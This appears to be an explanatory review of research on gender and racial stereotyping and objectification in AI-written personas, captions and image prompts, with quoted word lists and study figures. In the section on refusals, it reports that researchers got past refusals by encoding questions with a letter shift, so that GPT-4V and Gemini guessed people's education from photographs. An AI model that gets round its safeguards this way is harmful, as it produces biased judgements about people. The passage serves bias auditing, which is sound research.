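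Cheng and her colleagues found the distinguishing words by running the log-odds test twice for each group of women of colour. A word counts as distinctive of Asian women only if it is significantly more frequent in their personas than in those of White people, and significantly more frequent than in those of men. White people and men are the comparison groups because English-language text tends to treat them as defaults, mentioning race or gender mainly when someone is not White or not a man. Features that Asian women share with White women tend to drop out, so the lists show how the portraits differ, not most of what they contain.

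The table gives a selection of the words. All were significant for GPT-4, and some for GPT-3.5 as well.

| Personas | Some of the distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| Women of all races | delicate, petite, beautiful, grace, figure, curves, modest, jewelry |
| Men of all races | beard, build, jawline, trimmed, muscular, tall, sports, jeans |
| Asian women | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, silky, golden |
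| Black women | beautiful, strength, natural, curls, resilience, crown |
| Latina women | vibrant, cascades, curves, curvaceous, rhythm |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, abaya, modest, colorful, adorned, covered |

The men's list is almost as physical as the women's, and the two differ more in the kind of description. GPT-4's full list for women includes "stunning", "captivating", "luscious" and "hips", which rate a woman's looks or focus on her body. Many of the words for men describe size or neatness, such as "medium", "feet" (probably for height) and "neatly", although "chiseled" and "distinguished" are flattering too.

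Two features of the experiment may explain why personas of every group say so much about appearance. The word "describe" invites physical description. Cheng and her colleagues also capped GPT-4's answers at 150 tokens, a little over 100 words. If a persona begins with a woman examining her face in a mirror, as several of the published examples do, the cap may cut it off before she mentions her job or opinions. The cap was the same for men, so it can't explain why the words for women are different.

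Stories from the same study support this explanation. Cheng and her colleagues generated 30 stories about each group. The words that distinguished women's stories included "career", "independent" and "dreams", and none were about looks. With so few stories, the test would miss small differences like those Lucy and Bamman found in GPT-3's stories. Still, the personas' strong emphasis on women's bodies did not appear in the stories, where the women had something to do.

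### The types behind the words

In one example, GPT-4 describes an Asian woman with almond-shaped eyes, a golden complexion and a petite frame that lets her move through life without attracting attention. Cheng and her colleagues link this description to a long tradition in Western media of showing Asian women as exotic, submissive and sexually available. Nothing in the description is openly sexual, and "petite" is an ordinary word for a small woman. The example therefore shows the model reproducing a stereotype with a history of sexualisation, which is a weaker finding than sexualisation in the text itself.

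The Latina personas come closer to sexualisation. Cheng and her colleagues find a trope called tropicalism in them, which merges people from many countries into one sensual image of brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music. The words "curvaceous" and "rhythm" distinguished GPT-4's Latina women. The main significant word for GPT-3.5 was "vibrant", but a program trained to recognise the Latina personas also relied on "passionate", "dancing" and "spicy". The prompts asked only for a description of a Latina woman, so the emphasis on her curves came from the model.

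Personas of Middle Eastern and Black women are less sexual. Those of Middle Eastern women describe headscarves, long robes and modesty. The emphasis is on covering the body, but this still reduces a woman to her appearance if the persona includes little besides her clothes. Personas of Black women mention hair and beauty, but also strength and resilience. These are qualities of character, and resilience implies a will, so personas of Black women fit objectification less well than those of Asian and Latina women.

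Cheng and colleagues call the appearance words for minority groups "objectifying and dehumanizing", but the full personas don't always support this. One Asian woman invented by GPT-3.5 has a petite frame and almond-shaped eyes. She also has ambitions, works hard, defends minority rights and refuses to let other people's expectations limit her. The description is clichéd, but the woman in it thinks and makes choices. Because the study counted words across whole sets of personas, it can't show how often descriptions of a woman's looks replaced her plans and how often they appeared alongside them.

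### How praise can reduce someone to a type

These personas contain hardly any rude language. On a sentiment scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93, and none of the main distinguishing words was negative.

The word "petite" becomes a problem when it recurs across many portraits, because the women become interchangeable, which Nussbaum called fungibility. If a game studio asks for fifty Asian women and gets fifty small women with silky hair, it has effectively received the same character each time. Cheng and her colleagues make a similar point about essentialism, the habit of defining everyone in a group by the same few supposedly fixed traits.

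An older version of GPT-3.5 spared a White man this treatment in the persona it generated: "I like to play tennis. I am married. I have two kids." It described an Asian woman as coming from "a land of rice fields, tea plantations and pagodas" and as "a bit of a mystery". The man's description is duller, but it could belong to a particular person, and it doesn't present him as a representative of White people.

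Words chosen to counter a stereotype can still present a group as different. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was distinctive of women, especially Middle Eastern women, and "leader" of Black people. Cheng and her colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers are expected to say what is relevant. If a writer calls only the women independent, readers may infer that independence in a woman is notable. Psychologists have also linked the ideal of the resilient "Strong Black Woman" with distress and poor health, and Cheng and her colleagues argue that admiring people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal.

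The log-odds test doesn't separate accurate description from stereotype, and some of the words on the lists are accurate. Many Black women do have curls, for example. The prompt specified only a race and a gender, so it is reasonable for the personas to reflect them. This defence works for "curls" and "dark" hair, but it is much weaker for "curvaceous" or "delicate", because Latina women vary in body shape and Asian women vary in temperament.

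Some of ChatGPT's answers were refusals, which stated that describing someone by race promotes stereotypes. When the prompt asked directly for a description of a person of a given race and gender, such as an Asian woman, between 67 and 100 per cent of answers contained the phrase "language model", which the researchers took as a sign of refusal. No answers contained the phrase when the prompt asked ChatGPT to convey the person's race and gender without naming them, even though this prompt encouraged stereotypes most. The personas ChatGPT did write resembled those of the other models.

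### Are the models more stereotyped than people?

The abstract of *Marked Personas*, by Cheng and colleagues, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used more racial stereotypes than people who answered the same prompt. This comparison covers only portraits of Black and White people. The human responses came from an earlier study by Kambhatla and colleagues, in which Black and White Americans described themselves and then imagined themselves as a member of the other race. Cheng and her colleagues counted how many words in both sets of texts came from published lists of stereotypes about Black and White people.

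The models used more of the listed words than the human texts did, but only flattering ones such as "tall" and "athletic", while the human texts drew on a wider range. GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did, probably because it often described White men as tall and athletic. Cheng and her colleagues took this as evidence that fixed lists miss too much, which was one reason they used the log-odds test.

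So the comparison doesn't show whether people would also use words like "petite" or "curvaceous". If asked to imagine an Asian or Latina woman, they might have written something similar or worse.

### Which words recurred in newer models?

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, applied the same test to five open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 27B. They asked the models for self-descriptions and social media profiles from the same kinds of people. These are the ten most frequent distinguishing words in the self-descriptions of each group of women, with White men for comparison.

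| Group | Ten most frequent distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| Asian women | heritage, dark, petite, long, modern, almond-shaped, cultural, bun, golden, delicate |
| Black women | African, sister, strength, daughter, resilience, resilient, rich, justice, unapologetically, ancestors |
| Hispanic women | Latina, vibrant, proud, Spanish, heritage, warm, American, Latin, mujer, mi |
| Middle Eastern women | rich, heritage, faith, traditions, women, warmth, modernity, deeply, independent, tradition |
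| White women | blonde, long, wavy, yoga, slender, curly, approachable, fair, olive, blue |
| White men | short, outdoor, feet, straightforward, blue, starting, stubble, computer, beer, honesty |

"Petite", "almond-shaped" and "delicate" still appeared after the change of models and developers, as did "vibrant" for Hispanic women and "resilience" for Black women. "Curves" and "curvaceous" no longer appeared in the Hispanic list. That list includes Spanish words because the models sometimes switched to Spanish for Hispanic personas, although every prompt was in English.

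The list for White women is the most physical. Eight of its ten words probably refer to hair, skin, eyes or build, compared with about seven for Asian women and four for White men. The lists for Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern women consist mostly of words about culture, family and character. So these models did not consistently describe women of colour by their looks more than White women. Part of the gap may come from the test, since words for women of colour have to distinguish them from White people as well as from men. This doesn't affect the comparison between White women and White men, which resembles the sketches of Ruth and Paul Keller. Ruth is described as slender and wavy-haired, while Paul is given a computer, a beer and a reputation for honesty.

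Lutz and her colleagues also counted how many different distinguishing words each group had. After allowing for race and the form of the prompt, women had no more than men in any of the five models. Hispanic personas had significantly more than White ones in four of the models. But "petite" and "heritage" count the same in these totals, so equal totals for women and men don't mean equal attention to looks.

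Women and men did differ on a second measure. Lutz and her colleagues turned each text into an embedding and calculated the average distance between texts about the same group. In four of the five models, texts about women were more alike than texts about men. The differences were small (0.011 to 0.020, against typical values of about 0.25 to 0.5), but they bear more directly on the worry that models portray women as interchangeable than any single word does.

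The words that distinguished personas of nonbinary people were mainly about gender itself, such as "identity", "pronouns" and "binary". Neither *Marked Personas* nor this study used prompts that specified lesbian, bisexual or transgender women, so their results can't show whether a model describes those women differently from other women.

### Names and interviews

Lutz and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the form of the prompt changes how a model portrays a persona. They conveyed race and gender with a label ("a Hispanic woman"), with labelled categories ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), or with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They assigned the role by telling the model to be the person, asking it to think of her, or giving it the opening of an interview in which she had already answered questions about herself.

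Names and interviews both reduced the number of distinguishing words, in every model.

| Model | Change from using a name instead of a label | Change from using an interview instead of a direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 |

The study's regression estimates about 24 distinguishing words in the self-descriptions Llama 3.3 70B writes as Asian women when the prompt uses a label and a direct instruction. Replacing the label with a name lowers the estimate to about 10, and replacing the direct instruction with an interview lowers it to about 13. The largest drops occurred in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which started with the most distinguishing words. The smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, had the fewest.

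The study tracked four kinds of stereotype: resilience in Black personas, heritage and culture in all non-White ones, religion in Middle Eastern ones and gender identity in nonbinary ones. Using names and interviews reduced all four. The study included "petite" and "slender" in the table's totals but did not put them in any of the four categories or measure appearance words separately, so it doesn't show whether models describe Ms. Nguyen as petite less often than "an Asian woman".

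Using a name may also reduce stereotyping partly by hiding the group from the model. Lutz and her colleagues used "Jeanbaptiste" as a surname common among Black Americans, but one model described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. If a model doesn't recognise the intended group, it has less reason to use that group's stereotypes, but it isn't portraying the group either. The interview format had a different drawback, because it led some models to drop the role more often and answer as an AI assistant. Gemma did this in every response for certain combinations of prompt and group. The researchers removed those answers before counting.

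### When the prompt names only an occupation

Most people who ask a model for a character, such as a doctor or an engineer, don't specify race or gender, so the model fills them in. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without specifying race or gender. They inferred each person's gender from pronouns and titles such as "Ms.".

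In most occupations, including many that men dominate, the models wrote about women more often than men, and women's share of the texts exceeded their share of those jobs in the United States. The two newer models wrote about women even more often than GPT-3.5 did. These results fit Spillner's finding that most of the main characters in ChatGPT's stories about professions were women. Nonbinary people were absent from the GPT-3.5 and Llama texts, and from GPT-4o-mini's texts about most occupations.

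Mickel and her colleagues then asked whether the women and men in these texts differed in the same way as when a prompt specifies gender. They used an adjusted log-odds test to find the distinguishing words for each occupation, and took the embeddings of those words. They did the same for a second set of texts, in which the prompt asked for, say, "an engineer who is a woman". For any two sets of words C and T:

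> distance(C, T) = for each word in C, the cosine distance to the nearest word in T, averaged over C
>
> score = distance(C, words for requested women) − distance(C, words for requested men)

The score is negative when the words in C are closer to those for requested women, and positive when they are closer to those for requested men. When the prompt did not specify gender, GPT-4o-mini's words for women engineers included "empowered" and "young", and its words for men engineers included "startup" and "technical". When the prompt did specify gender, the words for women included "awards", "Stanford" and "underserved", and those for men included "venture" and "tackling".

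The scores were negative for women and positive for men in every occupation and model that the researchers could test. On average, the pattern was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5. So when a prompt doesn't specify an engineer's gender, the model doesn't simply describe a neutral engineer and choose "he" or "she" at random.

Once a model has written "she", the word affects the rest of the text much as it would if the user had typed it, which makes this result less surprising. But the study shows that the difference appears even when users never mention gender, and that including more women doesn't remove it.

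The score shows only that the wording differs, not whether the difference harms women. To find out what the words were about, Mickel and her colleagues grouped them into 1,500 clusters of related words. About 90 per cent of the clusters were at least 50 per cent more common for one gender, but this figure means little because the researchers had built the clusters from words that already distinguished women from men. The 30 clusters that were skewed towards one gender in at least three occupations for every model are more informative. Most of these were more common for women. The researchers' examples for women include "empathy", "yoga", "passion", "inspire", "awards", "diversity" and "advocate", while those for men include "sports" and "basketball".

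These clusters concern character, causes and achievement, and none of them is plainly about looks. Mickel and her colleagues argue that biographies full of inspiring, prize-winning women suggest that individual effort is enough to overcome unfair treatment, and that making women the advocates for diversity leaves them with the work of fixing that treatment. These objections may be right, but they are separate from objectification. A woman with awards and a cause has agency, and the words fit Manne's description of women as human givers better than they fit Nussbaum's list. These women get more credit for what they do than the "petite" and "curvaceous" women of *Marked Personas*, though the difference may owe as much to the prompt as to the models, since a biography of an engineer is expected to cover her career.

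### Is making women younger a form of objectification?

In a study that *Nature* published in October 2025, ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 résumés and made the women younger and less experienced than the men. The two differences are connected, because younger people have had less time to gain experience. Showing a separate bias about experience would require comparing women and men of the same age.

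Making a woman younger in an invented résumé affects her standing. An employer who reads two résumés for the same post will tend to trust the more experienced applicant with decisions, and an invented woman who is always the junior colleague will seldom give orders. Neither Nussbaum nor Langton lists youth as a feature of objectification, and a résumé doesn't normally describe a face or body, so making its owner younger can't by itself reduce her to her appearance. The effect is more like the gap in power between heroines and heroes in model-written stories than the attention to heroines' looks.

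Youth can be part of the objectification in a physical portrait. GPT-4 described a petite Asian woman's complexion as "smooth and seemingly untouched by time". The phrase presents her youth as a quality of her skin for someone to admire, and the reader learns nothing about her career from it. A standard of beauty that prizes young women could lead a writer both to lower a woman's age and to describe her skin, but the résumé result can't show that this is why ChatGPT made women younger.

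It is therefore better to measure youth as a separate bias that sometimes overlaps with objectification. A researcher can record the age in each portrait and compare women and men of the same age. Ruth and Paul Keller are both 34, so age can't explain why only one of them has a plan for the port.

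## How do models describe photographs of women?

Photographs allow a stricter test than stories or personas, because a researcher can show a model the same woman twice and change only what she wears. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues ran this test on nine models that match pictures to words, repeating experiments that psychologists had run on people (*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, 2022). Most of the models linked a woman less closely with her anger or sadness when she wore only a bra above the waist. Newer models write whole descriptions, and in tests from 2024 and 2025 they distinguished women by hair and blouses and men by ties and beards. This is weak evidence that they reduce women to their bodies.

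### How a model matches a picture to words

The nine models are versions of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP compares pictures with text and doesn't write descriptions itself. One half of it turns a picture into an embedding, and the other half turns a piece of text into an embedding in the same space, so a program can compute the cosine between a photograph and a phrase. In training, developers take a batch of pictures with their captions from the web and adjust the model to raise the cosine between each picture and its own caption, and to lower it between that picture and every other caption in the batch. OpenAI used 400 million pairs. After training, a high cosine means that the phrase is a likely caption for the picture.

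CLIP scores how well a caption matches a photograph by computing their cosine similarity. For a photograph of a woman frowning at a harbour radar, "angry woman" might score 0.27 and "woman" 0.25, so "angry woman" would be the better caption. If she had the same frown but wore a swimsuit, the scores might be 0.24 and 0.26, and the better caption would omit her anger. Programs use comparisons like these to search for, sort and caption pictures.

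Eight of the nine models came from OpenAI. The ninth, OpenCLIP, was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

### The same women in a shirt and in a bra

The photographs in the first experiment come from a database that psychologists built to study sexual objectification. Ten women posed from the waist up in a black shirt that covered the chest and in a black bra. They showed anger, sadness and happiness, each strongly and faintly. For each emotion and strength, Wolfe and colleagues compared 20 photographs of women in the shirt with 20 of women in the bra. They matched the photographs with phrases such as "angry woman" and "angry person", and with the same phrases without "angry".

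They then calculated *d*, the effect size of the embedding association test. A positive *d* means the emotional phrases, compared with the plain ones, fit the women in shirts better than the women in bras.

| Emotion | Strength of expression | Models with a significant positive effect | Range of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | strong | 7 of 9 | 0.26 to 1.37 |
| Anger | faint | 6 of 9 | 0.14 to 1.24 |
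| Sadness | strong | 5 of 9 | −0.06 to 1.61 |
| Sadness | faint | 5 of 9 | −0.13 to 1.50 |
| Happiness | strong | 2 of 9 | −1.08 to 1.26 |
| Happiness | faint | 1 of 9 | −0.43 to 0.82 |

An effect size of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, and most of the significant effects for anger are at least that large. OpenCLIP had the largest effect in every row, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's training data. But OpenAI's ViT-L14 showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, and it associated strong happiness more with the women in bras. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, uses ViT-L14's text encoder, so not every CLIP model that is important in practice has this bias.

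Wolfe and colleagues suggest that happiness behaves differently because people post so many happy photographs online that it has become the default. They also suggest that "happy" may describe the pleasure of whoever is looking at the woman.

CLIP may simply have learned how people caption pictures online. Many photographs of women in bras come from underwear shops and pornography, where a caption is likely to name the garment and unlikely to mention anger. The result would still be harmful, because the model would pass on people's habit of describing such women without mentioning their feelings. But any striking clothes might have the same effect, so photographs of the same women in diving suits would help to show whether undress is the cause.

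Each photograph is also a separate take, and the test relies on the emotion the woman was told to show. If she scowled less convincingly in a bra, the model would be right to find less anger in the picture.

Wolfe and colleagues also mapped which parts of a photograph most affected its match with a phrase such as "a photo of a sad person". On average, only the face mattered when the woman wore a shirt, but the chest also mattered when she wore a bra. They conclude that the chest distracts the model from her expression. But the maps reflect the match with the whole phrase, so the chest may be contributing to the match with "person" rather than "sad".

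The lack of men in the database is a larger gap in the design, and Wolfe and colleagues knew of no equivalent database that includes them. The models might also link anger less with men when they are shirtless. In the experiments by Gray and colleagues, showing more of the body changed how people judged the minds of both sexes. All ten women in the database were also white. The experiment therefore shows that most of these models link emotion less with white women when they are partly dressed, but it doesn't show that the models treat women differently from men.

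Clothing is also an imperfect proxy for objectification. Nussbaum's and Langton's lists describe ways of treating or regarding a person, and a woman in a bra may be an athlete or a patient. The photographs can only test how a model responds when more of a woman's body is visible.

### A captioner that leaves out feelings

The second experiment tested whether the bias also appears in captions written by a program called Antarctic Captions. The program uses CLIP to search 50,000 words and word pairs for those that best match a picture. A small language model turns them into sentences, and CLIP ranks the results. Wolfe and colleagues generated 1,000 captions for each photograph and counted words for the emotion the woman was showing, such as "scowling" for anger and "crying" for sadness.

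These words appeared less than half as often for the women in bras. Words for anger appeared less than once in 1,000 captions of angry women in bras. One caption described a woman who "models for men in a bra on a floor", adding male viewers who were not in the picture.

This result is closer to objectification than a difference in cosines is, because a short caption has room for only a few details, and mentioning a bra may leave no room to mention a frown. It also points in the opposite direction from Gray and colleagues, who found that people attribute *more* feeling to someone when they focus on that person's body. But leaving out a woman's emotion is not the same as judging that she can't feel it.

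The captioner is not independent evidence, because it used ViT-B32, a CLIP model that had already shown large effects for anger and sadness in the first experiment. The count also covers a thousand possible captions per picture, whereas a user would normally see one. The anger and sadness word lists both include "frown", "unhappy" and "serious", so the two results are partly based on the same words.

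### Professional women and sex

For the third experiment, Wolfe and colleagues searched Google for pictures of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives, and kept 20 of each, excluding sexually suggestive pictures. They compared the photographs with six phrases about a sexual partner, such as "person to kiss" and "person to undress", and six names for the profession, such as "surgeon" and "physician". A positive *d* means the photographs of women are more strongly associated with the sexual phrases, relative to the professional ones, than the photographs of men are.

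| Field | Models with a significant effect | Range of *d* | Median *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 3 of 9 | −0.07 to 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Medicine | 7 of 9 | 0.18 to 1.11 | 0.86 |
| Business | 8 of 9 | 0.32 to 1.20 | 0.89 |

The effect is weakest for science, which is surprising because the study of people that inspired this experiment was about scientists.

Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the models associate professional women with sex, but their figures don't quite establish this. If most web captions containing "CEO" accompany pictures of men, CLIP will match the word better with men, and that alone would make *d* positive. Testing a third set of phrases, such as "person to have lunch with", would help to show whether the result comes from linking women with sex or from linking "CEO" with men. The photographs also weren't matched for age, pose or dress, so the women and men may have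 differed in those ways.

### What newer models write

When current chatbots describe a picture, an image encoder such as CLIP typically passes its embeddings to a large language model, which writes the description. Alignment training also affects what the model writes about people. A bias in CLIP might therefore persist, shrink or disappear in the final description.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *VisBias*, collected 700 photographs from Google, with equal numbers of women and men in each of seven occupations and five racial groups. Each of six systems described every photograph 16 times, which gave 11,200 descriptions per system. The researchers used the log-odds test to find the words that distinguished descriptions of women from descriptions of men. The table leaves out pronouns and words such as "woman" and "male".

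| System | Words that distinguish women | Words that distinguish men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | hijab, makeup, blouse, blazer | tie, beard, suit, shirt |
| GPT-4o | hair, hijab, back, blazer, blouse, styled | tie, shirt, suit, blue, beard |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | long, hijab, hair, blouse, ponytail, young | tie, beard, NBA, shirt, doctor |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | back, pulled, ponytail, blazer, long, hijab, necklace | suit, tie, short, blue, shirt |
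| LLaVA 1.6 | blazer, hair, hijab, styled, nurses, blouse | tie, suit, doctor, beard |
| Midjourney | hijab, nurse, Muslim, girl, womancore, feminine | handsome, businessman, tie, suit, dotted |

Most of these words name visible things, for men as much as for women. The only compliment on anyone's looks is "handsome", and neither column contains a word for thought or feeling. "Young" and "girl" fit with ChatGPT's tendency to make women younger in résumés, although each word appears for only one system. Like the persona lists, these words don't show whether descriptions of women contain more physical detail overall.

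The clearest bias is in how the models describe occupations. The photographs included equal numbers of male and female doctors, and equal numbers of male and female nurses. Yet "doctor" distinguished descriptions of men from those of women for Gemini and LLaVA, while "nurse" or "nurses" distinguished descriptions of women for LLaVA and Midjourney. These words affect how much authority a woman appears to have more than how much of the text is about her body.

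Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves (2026), in *How LLMs See People*, examined which words occur together in descriptions of celebrity photographs, 300 from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 72B and 1,000 from Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. They used a program to sort each model's 100 most frequent words into clusters. "Hair" was the most frequent word for both models. In Llama's descriptions, "woman" was in a cluster with "attire", "elegance" and "professional", while "man" was in one with "face", "features" and "expression".

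The apparent contrast between a dressed figure and a face is only weak evidence. Roxo and colleagues picked the photographs at random, without matching women and men, and celebrities often dress up for the camera. The researchers also think that "woman" and "man" add little to the subjects of their clusters. The prompt asked for visible details of the face, body, clothes and posture and ruled out subjective judgements, so it called for the physical description that would count against a model in a story and discouraged words such as "beautiful".

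Qwen's descriptions rarely mentioned gender, whereas "woman" and "man" were among Llama's three most frequent words. Models differ so much in style that a classifier could identify which of four had written a caption 99.5 per cent of the time, according to *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026). For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often described the lighting, and Gemini 1.5 Pro often described the camera angle. A count of appearance words from one model is therefore not a reliable estimate for another.

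### Pictures that differ only in the person

The most closely matched comparison of women and men uses artificial images. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used 171,000 images generated in sets by Stable Diffusion. Each set shows the same scene, such as a mechanic at work, but varies the person's gender, race or body type. Five open models produced more than 57 million responses, and GPT-4o answered a smaller sample. Some prompts asked for a description or a life story, and others for five keywords about the person.

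The researchers scored the open models' responses with Perspective, a tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for qualities such as toxicity and flirtation. When one model, BakLLaVA, chose keywords for sets of pictures that varied in gender and body type, the most and least flirtatious responses in each set differed by 0.54 on average. In most of the models, pictures of young, thin or tattooed women got the highest flirtation scores. BakLLaVA's scores for women were especially high in pictures of dentists, bartenders, cashiers and drivers.

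The flirtation scores are the strongest sign of sexualisation in these newer descriptions, but they have two weaknesses. Howard and colleagues checked Perspective's toxicity scores, but not its flirtation scores, against human judgement, and Perspective may rate harmless compliments to women as flirtatious. Stable Diffusion may also have drawn the women more sexually than the men, in which case the models were partly describing what the images showed.

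The sexualising words "busty" and "curvy" occurred disproportionately often for Black women, as did "rapper", "basketball" and "jail" for Black men. The lists include words that were more frequent than expected for a group, even if they were rare. Howard and colleagues judged that most responses portrayed race and gender neutrally.

The study's results for competence don't support the idea that models portray women as lacking ability. The models used the fewest competence words for pictures of obese and old people, and three of them also used fewer for tattooed men than for other groups. When the models rated job performance from the picture alone, they gave women and men of the same build about the same scores, but scored obese people of both sexes lower than thin people.

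Counts of competence words can include remarks about looks. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) lists the competence words most strongly associated with "woman" in several models. For the largest version of Llama 3.2, the first was "graceful", just ahead of "precise". "Graceful" is a compliment, but it describes how a woman looks or moves more than how well she does her job.

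Models can also describe men less favourably than women. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that model-written captions of people in LAION-400M were less positive in tone for men and used crime-related words nearly three times as often for men as for women, though such words were rare for both sexes. A more positive tone towards women doesn't rule out objectification.

None of these newer studies repeated the comparison between photographs of women in a shirt and in a bra, or counted words for the emotions on people's faces. They did not test whether a current chatbot would mention a woman's anger when she is partly dressed.

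### When a model declines to comment

A refusal can make a model look fairer than it is. Huang, Qin and colleagues also asked models to guess people's income and education from their photographs. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini refused, and the study counted refusals as unbiased. The researchers then encoded the questions by shifting each letter three places along the alphabet. GPT-4V and Gemini answered the encoded questions, and both guessed higher levels of education for men than for women. GPT-4o still refused, which might mean either that it is unbiased or that it refuses more reliably.

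Refusals can also depend on who is in the picture. GPT-4o refused to give five keywords for 4 to 6 per cent of pictures of obese people, about five times its refusal rate for other body types. Howard and colleagues think this partly explains GPT-4o's low toxicity scores. If a model refused most often for women in swimsuits, an average over its remaining answers would leave out the pictures most likely to reveal objectification.

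Many developers and accessibility researchers recommend that models describe what is visible instead of guessing someone's gender. Wan and colleagues report that recent models increasingly do this. The practice can lead models to describe people's bodies in more detail, as when "a woman at a desk" becomes a person with long wavy hair and a slender build. Readers may still infer the person's gender from these details.

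Researchers who identify women in captions by searching for "she" and "woman" will miss descriptions in which the model replaced those words with details of the body. They need to group captions by what is known about each photograph, as the studies with balanced or matched pictures did.

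## What happens when a language model writes the prompt for an image?

Many image generators now pass a user's request through a language model first, so both the language model and the image model can add details about a woman's looks. So far, there is stronger evidence of sexualisation by the image model. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that pictures based on model-written descriptions looked no more sexual than pictures based on short prompts. An older image model sexualised women from some countries when no language model wrote the prompt.

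Suppose a user types "Ruth, who runs a harbour office". A language model with instructions to add visual detail might expand this into the following (invented) image prompt:

> A slim woman in her thirties with long chestnut hair stands at the window of a harbour office at dawn, soft golden light on her face, cranes and container ships behind her.

A text-to-image model then draws the scene. Most of these models start from random noise, like the static on an old television. One part of the model turns the prompt into embeddings, and another removes the noise a little at a time so that the picture comes to match the embeddings.

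The user didn't ask for a slim woman or chestnut hair, but a picture of Ruth has to show some build and some hair, and the image model will fill them in if the language model leaves them out. Counting appearance words is therefore a weaker measure of objectification in an image prompt than in a story. Checking what the woman is doing is more useful. The prompt above has Ruth standing in flattering light, when it could have had her tracking a ship on the radar.

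### Details that nobody asked for

One source of extra detail is the system prompt, a standing instruction that developers place before every user's request. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) prints the system prompts of four image generators. The one for SANA 1.5 tells the language model to add colours, shapes, sizes and textures to simple requests, and gives an example in which a sleeping cat becomes a small, fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill. The only people it mentions are a crowd in colourful clothing, in an example about a busy street, but a language model following it for a single person would probably describe hair, skin, build and clothes.

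Park and colleagues also had a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, expand 256 bare job titles into long image prompts. It turned "a credit analyst" into a woman in her late twenties in a sleek black suit and white blouse, and "a home health aide" into a woman in her late forties with a kind expression. "A cab driver" became a man with a weathered face and a worn leather jacket, and "an agricultural scientist" became a middle-aged man with a trimmed beard and glasses.

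The language model added details about looks, age and clothing for both sexes. None of these four descriptions is sexual, and the credit analyst has a determined expression that conveys expertise. She is also young, which is consistent with the résumés in which ChatGPT made women younger than men. But Park and colleagues picked most of these examples to illustrate stereotyping and didn't count how often each kind of detail appeared.

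Some systems don't produce a rewritten prompt that researchers can inspect. SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 send the language model's internal numbers straight to the part that draws the image. FLUX.2 does this too, though it can also write a longer prompt first. Without a rewritten prompt, researchers have to infer what the language model contributed to the image.

### Did model-written descriptions make pictures more sexual?

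In the most direct comparison, Dinkar and colleagues wrote 1,496 base prompts, each combining "man", "woman" or "non-binary person" with a physical feature or a general impression, such as "a charming man" or "a woman with narrow lips". GPT-4 supplied many of the adjectives and sorted them into positive (such as "radiant", "slim" and "voluptuous"), negative ("scruffy", "wrinkled" and "overweight") and neutral ("average", "tall" and "freckled").

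Three small language models (two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and DeepSeek 7B) then expanded every base prompt, producing 4,488 descriptions. The researchers used the set with the least repetitive wording to generate images. Two image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite, each generated two images per base prompt, one from the prompt itself and one from the longer description, for a total of 5,984 images.

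Dinkar and colleagues selected 300 base prompts and all four images for each, 1,200 images in total. To rate them, they invited women and non-binary people aged 18 to 35 in Britain who used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok. Sixty people took part, and the published summary lists all of them as women. Three people rated each image on eight questions, including how well it matched the short prompt, how old the person looked, and how much nudity or sexualisation it contained, from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work).

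The two routes did not differ significantly on any of the eight questions. On the sexual question, the published statistics imply that the averages differed by about 0.07 points on the six-point scale. The two image models did not differ significantly either, although Freepik trained F-Lite only on pictures labelled safe for work.

With 1,200 images, the experiment would probably have detected a large overall effect of the language model. But it can't show that the step is harmless to women, because this comparison pooled men, women and non-binary people. If the descriptions had made images of women more sexualised and images of men less so, the two changes could have cancelled out.

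The base prompts also limit the result because they were all about someone's looks. The study therefore tested whether a language model exaggerates a request about appearance, not whether it adds sexual detail to a request about something else, such as by giving Ruth a tight skirt. Testing that would take prompts such as "a woman who runs a harbour office" and "a man who runs a harbour office", with images made from both the original prompts and the language model's versions. The researchers also added an instruction to keep the language models from refusing, so the descriptions may differ from those an ordinary user would get.

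### Plain, flattering and "ugly" prompts

The kind of adjective in the base prompt mattered more than the route. Women in images from neutral prompts had the lowest sexual ratings of any group, which would be unexpected if the models simply sexualised women. The table shows how many points higher each other group's average was, with an asterisk where the difference is statistically significant.

| Adjective in the base prompt | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
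|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.05 | 0.43* |
| Positive | 0.19 | 0.62* | 0.25 |
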